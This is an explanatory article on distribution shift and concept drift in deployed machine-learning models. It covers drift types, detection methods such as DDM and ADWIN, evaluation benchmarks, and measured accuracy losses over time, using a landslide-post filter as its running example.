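# Distribution shift in deployed machine learning: where the assumptions behind drift adaptation fail

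## What is distribution shift, and what does it mean to adapt to it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it is later used on. A supervised model learns from examples labeled with correct answers, and its accuracy on new cases depends on how closely they resemble those examples. The resemblance tends to fade over months or years. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) lists some common causes: fraudsters devise new tricks while honest buyers take up mobile wallets, factory equipment ages, and patients change their habits or get sicker. A model that isn't updated keeps applying the old pattern. Adapting to distribution shift means updating the model while it is in use.

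A filter for social-media posts about landslides shows most of the ways data can change. Suprem, Musaev and Pu (2019), in *Concept Drift Adaptive Physical Event Detection for Social Media Streams*, chose landslides because, unlike earthquakes, they have no dedicated physical sensors, and posts appear sooner than confirmed reports. A program collects every post that contains "landslide", "mudslide" or "rockslide", and a classifier (a model that assigns each input to a category) separates posts about actual landslides from the rest. Suprem and Pu (2020), in *EventMapper*, found that over 60% of the posts collected by keyword were irrelevant, including posts about election landslides, an ice cream named Mississippi Mudslide and the Fleetwood Mac song "Landslide".

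### One distribution, split two ways

Write x for the input, here the text of a post, and y for its correct label, "relevant" or "irrelevant". The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of each pairing of text and label. Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution in training differs from the one in use:

P_train(x,y) ≠ P_use(x,y)

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, proposed this definition under the name "dataset shift", after collecting half a dozen rival names for the same idea. To say what kind of change has happened, one splits the joint distribution into factors, and there are two ways to do it:

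P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

In the first split, P(x) is how common each text is, and P(y|x) is the chance that a post with that text is relevant. In the second, P(y) is how common relevant posts are, and P(x|y) describes how people write when they mean a disaster and when they mean something else.

Virtual drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(x) that leaves P(y|x) unchanged. Suppose the platform raises its length limit and posts grow longer, but each text keeps the label it would have had before. The classifier can still become less accurate, because it is reliable mainly on inputs similar to its training examples. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a model that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons.

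Real drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of a label given the input. The post "Huge landslide in Ohio tonight" is probably about a physical landslide if it was written in July, and about an election if it was written in the first week of November. The text is the same but the correct label has changed, so a rule that was right in summer is wrong in November, and training on more summer examples will not fix it.

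Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. In an invented example, the word "massive" appears in 10% of relevant posts, meaning those about disasters, and 5% of irrelevant ones. In a wet month, 400 of 1,000 posts are relevant, so "massive" appears in 40 relevant posts and 30 irrelevant ones, and a post containing it is relevant 57% of the time. In a dry month, only 100 of 1,000 posts are relevant, so the word appears in 10 relevant posts and 45 irrelevant ones, and the figure drops to 18%. The better guess for a post containing "massive" changes from relevant to irrelevant, even though people use the word at the same rate in each kind of post.

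The three types overlap. Label shift usually brings real drift with it, as in the calculation above, where P(y|x) also changed. The exception is a task where the text fully determines the label. P(y|x) is then always 0 or 1, and a change in the mix of labels changes only P(x). Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) state the general constraint in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that P(y) cannot change unless P(y|x) or P(x) also changes.

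The natural split depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues associate covariate shift with the first case, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift with the second, as when a disease causes symptoms. Landslide posts are an example of the second case, because the event happens before anyone posts about it. But in a real November, P(x|y) changes along with P(y), because election posts multiply within the irrelevant class while posts about the song and the ice cream do not, so the change is not purely label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer than the pure types and considered them too hard to solve. Fourteen years later, Khan and Sadaoui treat mixtures of real and virtual drift as usual in card fraud.

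The type of a drift also depends on what the input includes. If the landslide filter receives the date along with the text, it can use one fixed rule all year, under which the same text refers to a mudslide in July and an election in November. What was real drift is then a change in which inputs arrive. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, the standard survey of the field, note that most work instead assumes the change comes from a hidden context that the learning system cannot observe.

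### Drift in time

Some distribution shift is present from the start rather than developing over time. The Dive into Deep Learning chapter describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age and hormone levels, but it would have been useless on real patients. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes two research fields that developed around this difference. One handles a change from a source dataset to a target dataset, and the other handles a data stream that changes over time.

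Concept drift, or drift for short, is distribution shift in a data stream. It occurs between times t and u when P_t(x,y) ≠ P_u(x,y). *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives an equivalent test that is easier to picture. Each item is stamped with its time of arrival, and there is no drift if and only if the timestamp and the item are statistically independent, meaning that the timestamp gives no information about the item. Real drift occurs when the timestamp still helps to predict the label y after the input x is known.

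Webb and colleagues measure a drift by its magnitude (the distance between the distributions at the start and at the end), its duration, its rate, and the length of the path it takes. A stream whose distribution moves far from where it started and then returns most of the way has a long path but a small magnitude. Most of the literature instead sorts drift into a few named patterns. In the table, the landslide examples of sudden, gradual and recurring drift are adapted from Suprem and Pu, and the other two are invented.

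| Pattern | What happens | In the landslide stream |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden (abrupt) | One distribution replaces another at a single moment | A viral meme turns "mudslide" into a joke overnight |
| Gradual | Old and new distributions coexist, and the new one gains share | A new use of the word spreads from one group of users to the next |
| Incremental | The distribution moves through a series of intermediate stages | Posts get slightly longer every month |
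| Recurring | An earlier distribution comes back | Election posts return each October and November |
| Short-lived (flash, blip) | A new distribution appears and soon vanishes | A film called "Landslide" fills the stream for a weekend |

Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse because both are slow. In gradual drift, each item comes from either the old distribution or the new one, so P_t = (1 − a) P_old + a P_new, with a rising from 0 to 1. In incremental drift, items also come from intermediate distributions, as with the readings of a sensor that slowly wears out. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) notes that some authors count incremental drift as a kind of gradual drift.

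Authors disagree more about short-lived drift. Webb and colleagues define "blip drift" as a separate category, with a maximum duration that depends on the application. *Spiking Neural Networks and Online Learning* (2019) classes a blip as an outlier that calls for no adaptation, because it does not affect future data. This seems too relaxed for a system that reports disasters, since a weekend of false landslide reports does real harm. Nobody can tell on the first day whether a shift is a blip or the start of a lasting change.

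### What authors mean by "concept drift"

Papers define "concept drift" differently. Gama and colleagues and Webb and colleagues use it for any change in the joint distribution over time. Hinder and colleagues report that others reserve it for real drift and call virtual drift "data drift", or reserve it for continuous change and call an abrupt change "concept shift". *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) restricts the term to unforeseeable changes, so it treats the seasons as part of the concept because summers are hotter than winters every year. By that standard, the yearly surge in election posts would not count as drift either, at least for someone who knew to expect it.

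*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* lists seven names for a change in only P(y|x). One of them is "population drift", which Moreno-Torres and colleagues give as another name for covariate shift, where P(y|x) stays the same.

Below, "distribution shift" means any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. "Concept drift" and "drift" both mean distribution shift that occurs over time in a stream, whether or not it was foreseeable. Real drift, virtual drift and label shift have the meanings defined above.

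### The adaptation loop

Gama and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. Call the current model L_t.

1. Predict. A post x_t arrives and the model outputs a label, ŷ_t = L_t(x_t).
2. Diagnose. The correct label y_t arrives, and the system computes the loss, a number for how wrong the prediction was.
3. Update. The system may use the pair (x_t, y_t) to produce a new model L_{t+1}, or it may keep the old one.

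Then the next post arrives. Methods differ mainly in how they decide on step 3, and they fall into two families.

Active (or "informed") methods adapt when they detect drift. Khan and Sadaoui describe the general procedure. The system first trains a classifier on an initial labelled set. It adds each new post to a store of recent posts, dropping the oldest if the store is full, then predicts the post's label and updates a measure of possible drift, such as the recent error rate. A drift detector, which is a statistical test on that measure, compares it with a threshold. If the measure crosses the threshold, the system retrains the classifier on the recent posts with their correct labels, empties the store and continues. Many detectors also have a lower warning threshold, at which the system starts to set posts aside in case it needs them.

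Passive methods (also called "blind") update the model continually, without first detecting a change. The simplest uses a sliding window, training the model on only the latest w examples. The hard part is choosing w. A short window lets the model adapt quickly after a change but gives it little data to learn from when the data is stable. Lengthening the window improves performance in stable periods but slows adaptation.

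Fading weights reduce an example's influence gradually instead of dropping it when it leaves the window. An example that arrived j steps ago has weight exp(−λj). With λ = 0.01, an example loses half its weight after about 69 more posts, and with λ = 0, every example keeps its full weight.

An ensemble is a set of models that vote. In Dynamic Weighted Majority, a well-known design that Gama and colleagues describe, each model has a weight, which the system multiplies by a constant below 1 whenever the model gets a post wrong. If the weighted vote is wrong, the system adds a new model with weight 1. It drops any model whose weight falls too low and trains all the models it keeps on the new post. An ensemble is also a convenient way to keep old knowledge. For example, a system can deactivate its election-season model in December and reactivate it the next October.

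A passive method forgets at the same rate whether or not the data is changing, so it discards good examples in stable periods and reacts slowly after an abrupt change. *Spiking Neural Networks and Online Learning* accordingly recommends active methods for abrupt drift and passive ones for gradual and recurring drift. Active methods that discard their model at every alarm have a different weakness. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) points out that a reset suits real drift, where old examples are misleading, but discards useful examples under virtual drift, where the old labels are still correct. A less drastic option is to replace only the part of the model that has become inaccurate, such as one branch of a decision tree.

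In practice, the families overlap. Khan and Sadaoui classify Adaptive Random Forest as "passive", while Suprem and colleagues describe it as a forest of decision trees with a drift detector, which prunes poorly performing trees when the detector detects drift.

### Scoring a model on a moving stream

The ordinary way to test a classifier is cross-validation, which means shuffling the data, training on one part, testing on another, and repeating with different parts. On a drifting stream, shuffling mixes up the order of events, so a model might train on November's posts before being tested on July's. Researchers therefore mostly use prequential evaluation, also known as test-then-train, in which the model predicts each item's label and then trains on the item with its true label. This way, the model is always tested on items it hasn't yet learned from, no data has to be held out for testing,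 and the running total of losses shows how accuracy changes over time.

A plain running average makes that curve slow to respond to change. If a filter is right on 95% of its first 10,000 posts and then, when an election arrives, on 50% of the next 500, its average over the whole stream is still almost 93%. Averaging over only the latest 500 posts gives 50%, which is what a user would notice. Gama and colleagues therefore describe versions with a sliding window or fading weights. They also warn that one pass through one stream tests a method on a single order of events, and suggest repeating the test on partly reshuffled copies that keep neighbouring items close together.

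The standard form of the procedure requires a correct label for every item as soon as the model has made its prediction. A replayed archive of labelled posts meets this requirement, but a live stream may not.

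## What do adaptation methods assume about the world?

Immediate labels are one of four things that most drift-adaptation methods take for granted, according to Suprem (2020), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Weak Supervision on Streaming Unlabeled Data*. Suprem works on the landslide filter, and compares each assumption with what a stream of posts really looks like:

- Clean data: the stream contains little or no noise. Social-media posts are short, messy, and give a classifier little to go on.
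- Known drift: the designer knows the direction, type and scale of the change. On social media, new words spread and users change their habits at random, and nobody can say how far the language will move.
- Immediate feedback: correct labels arrive at once and in "proportional" quantity, which presumably means that labels keep pace with the data. The web produces over 500 million posts a day. Labelling just 0.01% of them by hand would take more than 20 people working eight-hour days.
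- Strong signal: relevant examples are plentiful. In Suprem's disaster data, almost 94% of posts were irrelevant even after keyword filtering.

Suprem uses "noise" for both garbled data and readable posts about the wrong subject, but the two cause different problems. A mislabelled post trains the model on false information. Posts about the Fleetwood Mac song "Landslide" are still accurate training examples if they are labelled correctly, and they cause difficulty only because they outnumber the useful posts.

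Suprem calls a dataset that meets all four assumptions "closed". Its distribution is known in advance, and experts are available to adjust the model when the data drifts. Suprem calls drift without these conditions "adversarial", though there is no attacker here, such as a spammer probing a filter. People who write about elections and ice cream make the task hard without knowing that the filter exists.

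Suprem claims that most methods assume a closed world, but supports this with a handful of citations rather than a count of the methods that do. One of the cited papers introduced the Drift Detection Method, a standard drift detector, so it is a good place to check the claim. But every method has to assume something about the future.

### Guessing where the next item comes from

Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, considers a model that has seen t labelled items and must label item t+1. Let S_t be the source of item t, meaning the distribution that generates it. Nobody knows S_{t+1} for certain, so the designer has to make a "future assumption", and Žliobaitė distinguishes three options:

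1. Assume that S_{t+1} = S_t, so the next item comes from the same source as the last one.
2. Estimate S_{t+1} from the unlabelled item itself, for example by finding the past items closest to it.
3. Predict the change, using a rule learned from earlier changes.

Most adaptation methods assume that the next item will resemble the most recent ones, though Žliobaitė notes that authors rarely say so. For example, training on a sliding window of the latest 500 posts makes sense only if the next post will resemble them. A table of published algorithms in Žliobaitė's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Training Set Formation* (2010), puts change detectors in this group too, and lists them as designed for sudden drift. The thesis also explicitly states a basic assumption about feedback, which is unusual: each item's label arrives before the next item does.

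Žliobaitė concludes that the designer of an adaptive method also has to assume something about the type of change. Even with only two possible sources, a stream of t items can be drawn from them in 2^t ways, which is over a million for 20 items, and no method can prepare for all of them. When a gradual drift begins, the first few items from the new source look just like random errors, so a designer who doesn't know how noisy the data is will struggle to recognise the drift.

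Continual learning trains a model on a sequence of distributions without letting it forget the earlier ones. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (Lesort, Caccia and Rish, 2021) describes a hidden "context" that determines the current distribution. The closed-world assumption in this field is that the set of contexts is finite. In the paper's example, a robot exploring a building eventually visits every room, and from then on every change takes it somewhere it has already been. In an open-ended world, by contrast, new contexts may keep appearing forever.

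The assumption that a finite set of contexts recurs is weaker than Suprem's four assumptions. The data can still be noisy, labels can still arrive late, and the robot may not know which room comes next. But old models are worth keeping, because they will be useful again. The landslide stream partly satisfies this assumption, since elections recur, but nobody could have listed in advance every song, meme and film that would use the word "landslide".

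Lesort and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version of the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, in which the context stays the same from one step to the next with probability α. If α = 0.99, a context lasts 100 steps on average. They observe that most continual-learning benchmarks assume such stable stretches, which help with both training and evaluation. Theorists make a related assumption when they bound how far a distribution can move per step. Whether 100 steps is long enough depends on how many items a method needs before it can react, which one can calculate for a particular detector.

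### The Drift Detection Method

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, treat each prediction as a coin toss that comes out right or wrong. While the distribution is stable, a model that keeps learning should make errors less and less often, so a significant rise in its error rate suggests drift. After n labelled items, let p be the share the model got wrong. The standard deviation of that share is

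s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The method then works as follows:

1. The model predicts a label, the correct label arrives, and the method updates p and s.
2. If p + s is the lowest value so far, the method stores the current values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, the method issues a warning and starts to store items.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, it raises an alarm, discards the model, and trains a new one on the items that arrived since the warning.

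If the error rate falls again before the alarm, the method treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

Suppose the landslide filter has labelled 1,000 posts and got 100 wrong, and that this is its lowest point so far. Then p_min = 0.1 and s_min = √(0.1 × 0.9/1000) ≈ 0.0095, which puts the warning level at about 0.119 and the alarm level at about 0.128. Now an election campaign starts and the filter gets 30% of new posts wrong. After k more posts, its overall error rate is

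p = (100 + 0.3k)/(1000 + k)

If the errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after 49 posts and the alarm after 104. The new model trains on the 56 posts from the warning to the alarm.

That fast reaction depends on all four assumptions, most obviously on immediate feedback, because the method counts labelled posts. If people label only one post in a hundred, chosen at random, those 104 labels take 10,400 posts to collect. If each label takes a week to arrive, the alarm comes at least a week late.

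Clean data matters because the method cannot distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong label. Suppose there is no drift, but a labelling fault flips a quarter of the labels at random. The filter is still wrong on 10% of posts, but its measured error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.3. This is the same jump as before, so the alarm again comes after 104 posts. The system then throws away a good model and trains a replacement on 56 posts, about 14 of which have the wrong label.

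With these thresholds, detection time also depends heavily on the size of the drift and how long the error rate was stable beforehand. If the error rate rises to 13% instead of 30%, the alarm takes about 3,750 posts. If the filter had a stable history of 10,000 posts before a jump to 30%, the alarm takes about 308 posts instead of 104, because p, a plain running average, responds slowly after a long stable period. A change that doesn't raise the error rate never triggers an alarm.

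Weak signal causes two problems. If 6% of posts are relevant, the 56 posts for the new model include only three or four about real landslides, which is hardly enough to learn from. The drift may also be hard to detect. Suppose a filter catches every relevant post and wrongly accepts a few irrelevant ones, for a total error rate of 2%. If it then starts to miss half of all relevant posts, a serious failure for a system meant to find landslides, its total error rate rises only to 5%. When this happens after 1,000 stable posts, the alarm takes about 420 more posts to go off, by which time the filter has missed a dozen or so reports of landslides.

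### ADWIN

ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing"), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids the problem of the long history. It keeps a window of recent items and compares parts of it with each other (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2024, *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings*). For error monitoring, each item is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The basic version tries every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the oldest items. The window therefore grows while the data is stable and shrinks after a change, so the designer doesn't have to choose its length.

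For a window of n items, cut into parts of n₀ and n₁, the threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ is the chance of a false alarm that the designer is willing to accept. With δ = 0.01, the jump from 10% to 30% takes about 195 labelled posts to detect, whether the stable history was 1,000 posts or 10,000. ADWIN is slower than the Drift Detection Method in the first case and faster in the second.

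ADWIN needs a correct label for every prediction to monitor a model's error rate, and a burst of wrong labels distorts that rate. Its mathematical guarantee against false alarms also assumes that items are independent, which posts about a landslide are not, because people copy and answer each other. ADWIN can instead monitor a quantity that needs no labels, such as post length, but it then detects changes in that quantity whether or not they make the model less accurate.

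### Planted drift

Researchers usually test a drift detector by building a data stream and planting a drift in it. STAGGER, one of the oldest such streams, consists of objects with a size, a colour and a shape. At first, only small red objects are labelled "positive". The rule then changes to objects that are green or circular, and later to objects that are medium or large. A small red square is positive under the first rule and negative under the other two. The experimenter knows exactly when each rule starts, so can count how many objects pass before a detector reacts.

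Gama, Medas and colleagues tested their method on eight artificial streams, including STAGGER, with 1,000 items per rule. These streams satisfy most of the assumptions that Suprem criticizes. Half of the items belong to each class, so the signal is strong. Only one stream, GAUSS, is explicitly noisy. Most of the drifts are abrupt, and in several streams the new rule is the old one reversed, which is about the largest change possible. The label arrives after every prediction. STAGGER has only 12 possible inputs, so all of them soon appear in the stream.

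Under these conditions, the method often helped a great deal. On STAGGER, it cut a neural network's final error from 35.1% to 0.2%. But the benefit depended on the model. A perceptron, which can only separate classes with a straight boundary, did no better on GAUSS with detection (38.6% error) than without it (38.4%).

Suprem's charge is only partly fair to this paper, because Gama, Medas and colleagues also tested the method on real data. Their electricity dataset has 45,312 items, one for each half-hour of trading in New South Wales from May 1996 to December 1998, and the task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the last 24 hours. They say they don't know when drift occurs in the data, or whether it occurs at all, so they could measure only whether the method improved predictions. On the final day, a decision tree trained on all the earlier data had an error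 rate of 18.7%, against 10.4% for a tree trained on the data that the method selected. A day has only 48 half-hours, so the difference is 9 errors against 5. Over the final week, the error rates were 23.5% and 19.9%, a smaller gain on a larger sample.

Later researchers could choose between synthetic and real data. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), which shares its main title with Žliobaitė's overview, lists 10 popular synthetic datasets and 14 public benchmark datasets. But Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues argue that in some well-known real datasets, each label depends strongly on the ones before it. In that case, a rule that just repeats the last label can score well without using the input, so a good score is little evidence that a method adapts to drift.

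### The 2026 benchmark

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, combine the two approaches by planting drift in real data. They take seven datasets, including the electricity one, and choose a random moment between 50% and 80% of the way through each stream. From then on they alter the data in one of four ways:

- Feature filtering drops every item in which a chosen feature is above its median. This is virtual drift.
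- Feature permutation rearranges the input features, as if someone had swapped the columns of a spreadsheet.
- A class-prior change drops items of one class at random. This is label shift.
- A class swap gives the items of one class the label of another. This is real drift.

Each change can be abrupt or gradual, and the new benchmark repeats each test 50 times with different random choices. It also corrects two problems in earlier evaluations. Researchers often tuned a detector on the same data they tested it on, so the benchmark takes the settings for each dataset from the other six. An earlier version of the F1 score also gave full credit for an alarm that came far too late, so the benchmark counts an alarm only if it comes within a deadline, which is between 500 and 2,500 items after the drift is complete. The 3,750-post alarm in the example above would miss the deadline on all seven datasets.

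The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of drifts detected), and 1 is perfect. These are the average scores of five of the 14 detectors on abrupt drift:

| Detector | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Class swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
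| Drift Detection Method | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four detectors monitor the model's errors. ABCD(X) uses only the inputs, so it detects swapped features almost perfectly but misses drift that changes only the labels. Choosing between the detectors requires some idea of what kind of drift to expect. SEED and STEPD are the most consistent, and Cerqueira and colleagues recommend them when the type of drift is unknown.

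Even so, the scores are low for a test that keeps so much of the closed world. Every run has exactly one drift, and the correct label follows every prediction, which the paper acknowledges is often unrealistic. On gradual drift, the Drift Detection Method caught most of the changes, but at least 92% of its alarms were false. The scores may be low partly because the classifier trains on every item as it arrives. It starts to recover at once, so the rise in errors may fade before a detector has enough evidence. Detection is evidently still difficult, even though Suprem's four assumptions make it easier.

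The benchmark also shuffles each dataset before adding drift, so that any drift already in it can't confuse the results. As the paper points out, this destroys the order of events that a real stream has. The electricity data, for example, keeps its real individual items but loses its daily and yearly cycles.

### In defence of the closed world

Planting drift makes sense because it is the only kind whose timing is known exactly. Garcia and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on text streams from 2018 to August 2024 and found just one dataset with labelled drifts, which were changes of sentiment during a soccer match. Almeida and colleagues report no consensus on whether two of the most common real datasets, Forest Covertype and Nebraska Weather, contain drift at all. The 2026 benchmark includes both, but it shuffles the data, so whether the originals contained drift doesn't matter there.

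An alternative to planting drift is to let each detector trigger retraining on a real stream and see which leads to the fewest errors. This doesn't require knowing when the drift happened, but Cerqueira and colleagues object that the result depends on how well the model relearns as well as on the quality of the detector. A detector that raised alarms at random could do well if frequent retraining happened to help. Planted drift is better for measuring delay and false alarms, while the retraining test is closer to what a user cares about.

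Some applications meet the assumptions, at least in part. Someone who forecasts electricity demand for the next half-hour can read the actual demand off a meter half an hour later. In *An overview of concept drift applications*, Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama give the similar example of food sales, where the correct answer is available at the next time step. They contrast this with credit scoring, where a bank may wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaulted, and with spam filtering, where a system can ask the user whether a message is spam. They also concede that drift research has often taken place in "artificial and somewhat isolated settings".

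Žliobaitė and colleagues note a more general problem with monitoring: if the correct answers were easy to get, nobody would need a model to predict them. Forecasts are an exception because their labels become available once the predicted time has passed. But a post in the landslide filter is already relevant or irrelevant when it appears, so waiting doesn't produce a label and somebody has to check the post.

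An application can also meet one assumption and fail another. A click on an online advertisement gives feedback within seconds, though a system has to wait longer to conclude that a user won't click. But most people ignore most advertisements, so the signal is weak. Electricity forecasting probably comes closest to the closed world, because it has frequent measurements and well-known cycles. Yet during the period covered by the New South Wales data, the market expanded to include neighbouring regions. Producers could then sell their surplus there, which dampened extreme prices in a way that no daily or yearly cycle would have predicted.

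## How much accuracy do models lose as their data shifts?

Measured losses range from zero to half of a model's advantage over guessing. Most of the figures come from frozen models, which researchers train once and test on later data without updating them. Their losses show how much accuracy an adaptation method might recover.

### Portraits, reviews and papers

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured these losses for dozens of neural networks on three dated datasets. The dataset that covers the longest period is Yearbook, a collection of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013. The task is to tell male students from female ones. For each year, they trained a model on the portraits up to that year and tested it on every year separately. The loss is the average accuracy on unseen portraits from a model's own cutoff year minus the average accuracy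 on later years, with both averages taken across all models.

Holzinger and Colletti trained 12 of the models from scratch. The other nine were frozen pretrained encoders, networks that someone else had already trained on a large, general collection of images. They left these networks unchanged and trained only a small final layer on the portraits. The table shows a selection of the models. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the last column divides each model's drop in accuracy by its initial advantage over 50%.

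| Model | Accuracy in cutoff year | Accuracy in later years | Loss in points | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large residual network | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| Small multilayer perceptron | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S (frozen) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP-B32 (frozen) | 73.2% | 64.1% | 9.1 | 39% |
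| DINOv3-S (frozen) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

The convolutional network remains the most accurate model in later years, and all the convolutional and residual networks beat all nine frozen encoders there. Someone choosing a model for this task should therefore go by later accuracy rather than the size of the loss. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the models that fit their own period best degrade fastest, because they rely on details that soon go out of date, while frozen encoders degrade more gently. This pattern holds in percentage points, but a model that starts at 66% has only 16 points to lose before it is guessing. By the measure in the last column, the convolutional network holds up better than most of the frozen encoders. The portraits are only 32 by 32 pixels, which may be part of why the encoders did badly.

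The frozen encoders did not always lose less accuracy than the convolutional networks. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, the encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 16.7.

Frozen encoders also have an advantage here that they would lack in real use. DINOv3, for example, dates from 2025 and was trained on modern photographs, so a "1944" model built on it uses features learned from images taken long after 1944.

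The second dataset is a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the task is to predict a review's star rating from its text. Performance is measured by squared error, averaged so that each of the five ratings counts equally. The error of a small recurrent network, which reads a review word by word, rose 17% on later reviews, from 0.68 to 0.80. The error of DeBERTa-v3, a frozen language model, rose 5%, from 0.81 to 0.85. Again, the model whose error rose less had the higher error in both periods.

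Most models lost very little on the third dataset, where the task was to assign papers posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2000 to 2025 to seven subject categories. The score was the probability that a model ranks a random paper from a category above a random paper from outside it, so guessing gets 50%. The models that Holzinger and Colletti trained started at around 97% or 98% and lost about three points. DeBERTa-v3, the steadiest model on the reviews, lost 6.5 points, more than all but one of the other models. All the trained text models used word representations from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, so even those with a cutoff of 2000 had some exposure to later vocabulary.

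### Does large-scale pretraining shrink the loss?

Pretraining on more data makes models more accurate, but the evidence that it makes them age more slowly is mixed.

Language models certainly do age. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of web text, using three collections that together span 2013 to 2025. Let L(s,t) be the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. They report the excess error,

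ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

which compares the model with one trained on the test year itself. The subtraction matters because text from some years is harder to predict than text from others, whichever model does the predicting. The excess error grew smoothly with the gap between the two years, and it was larger when a model trained on the past had to predict the future than the other way round. Deployed models always face the harder direction.

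Part of this shift comes from how people collect the data. Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, expanded its coverage in 2017, and the number of distinct websites in the collections doubled or tripled that year. Text written by language models became more common after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

These models are small by current standards, and Thomas and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment at several sizes. They did test two much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, on questions from different years. Both models did worse on questions from later years when predicting which paper a scientific passage cites, but better on later questions about the news. The news articles end in 2020, long before OpenAI released either model, so the scores varied even across years that the training data could have covered.

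*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models' accuracy on the current version of medical guidelines. Larger models such as GPT-5 were more accurate than smaller ones, but every model did worse on newer guidelines. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the guideline's year, without a sharp drop at the model's training data cutoff. This is probably because people keep writing about a guideline for years after its publication, so the training data contains little text about guidelines published just before the cutoff.

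*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes FreshBench, a test that Zhu and colleagues built from dated papers, news articles and Wikipedia edits. They found that newer language models were more capable but often lost accuracy faster on material from after their release. This doesn't necessarily make the newer models a worse choice, because a more capable model has more accuracy to lose, as with the convolutional networks on Yearbook.

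The wording of a test's questions can also create or remove a decline in scores. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions drawn from 26 months of arXiv papers. Scores did not fall after the models' training cutoffs when a language model wrote the questions, but they did fall when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. Having a language model reword the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test with a known decline, also removed that decline, although the solutions stayed the same. A model that has memorised a problem's exact wording would lose its advantage once the wording changed, so some apparent aging may reflect a lack of memorised answers to newer questions.

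A tabular foundation model, the equivalent of a large language model for spreadsheets and database tables, learns from a great many tables and then makes predictions for a new one by taking its labelled rows as input, with no further training. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares such models with older methods on 142 datasets, some of which are split by date, so that models are tested only on rows later than their training rows. The foundation models did badly overall on the datasets split by date, but this seems to be because those datasets were larger. Of the datasets split by date, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, against 8% of the others. After the researchers controlled for size, a split by date had no significant effect on how the best foundation model ranked. Some of the researchers work for a company that develops these models. The comparison also only ranks the methods, and the ranks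 would stay the same if every method lost ten points on future data, so it can't show that pretraining reduces the loss.

### Data that barely changed

Some models lose very little accuracy as their data shifts. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to list the broken neck bones described in radiology reports. The training data was 1,064 reports from 2017, and the test data was 7,503 reports from 2018 to 2022. Over that time, the patients' ages, the share of patients with fractures, and the length and vocabulary of the reports all changed measurably, but a model with 4 billion parameters maintained its performance, with an average F1 score of 0.89 over 90-day windows.

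This makes sense if the change was mostly virtual drift and label shift. Different patients came in and the reports changed in length and vocabulary, but a sentence that described a broken vertebra in 2017 still described one in 2022.

The study also provides some evidence that larger models' scores are more consistent across windows. With ordinary fine-tuning, the standard deviation of the score across windows was 16% of the average for a model with 1 billion parameters, 7% for one with 4 billion and 6% for one with 12 billion. Some of that variation is chance, because only 71 of the test reports, or three or four per window, describe a fracture of the third vertebra.

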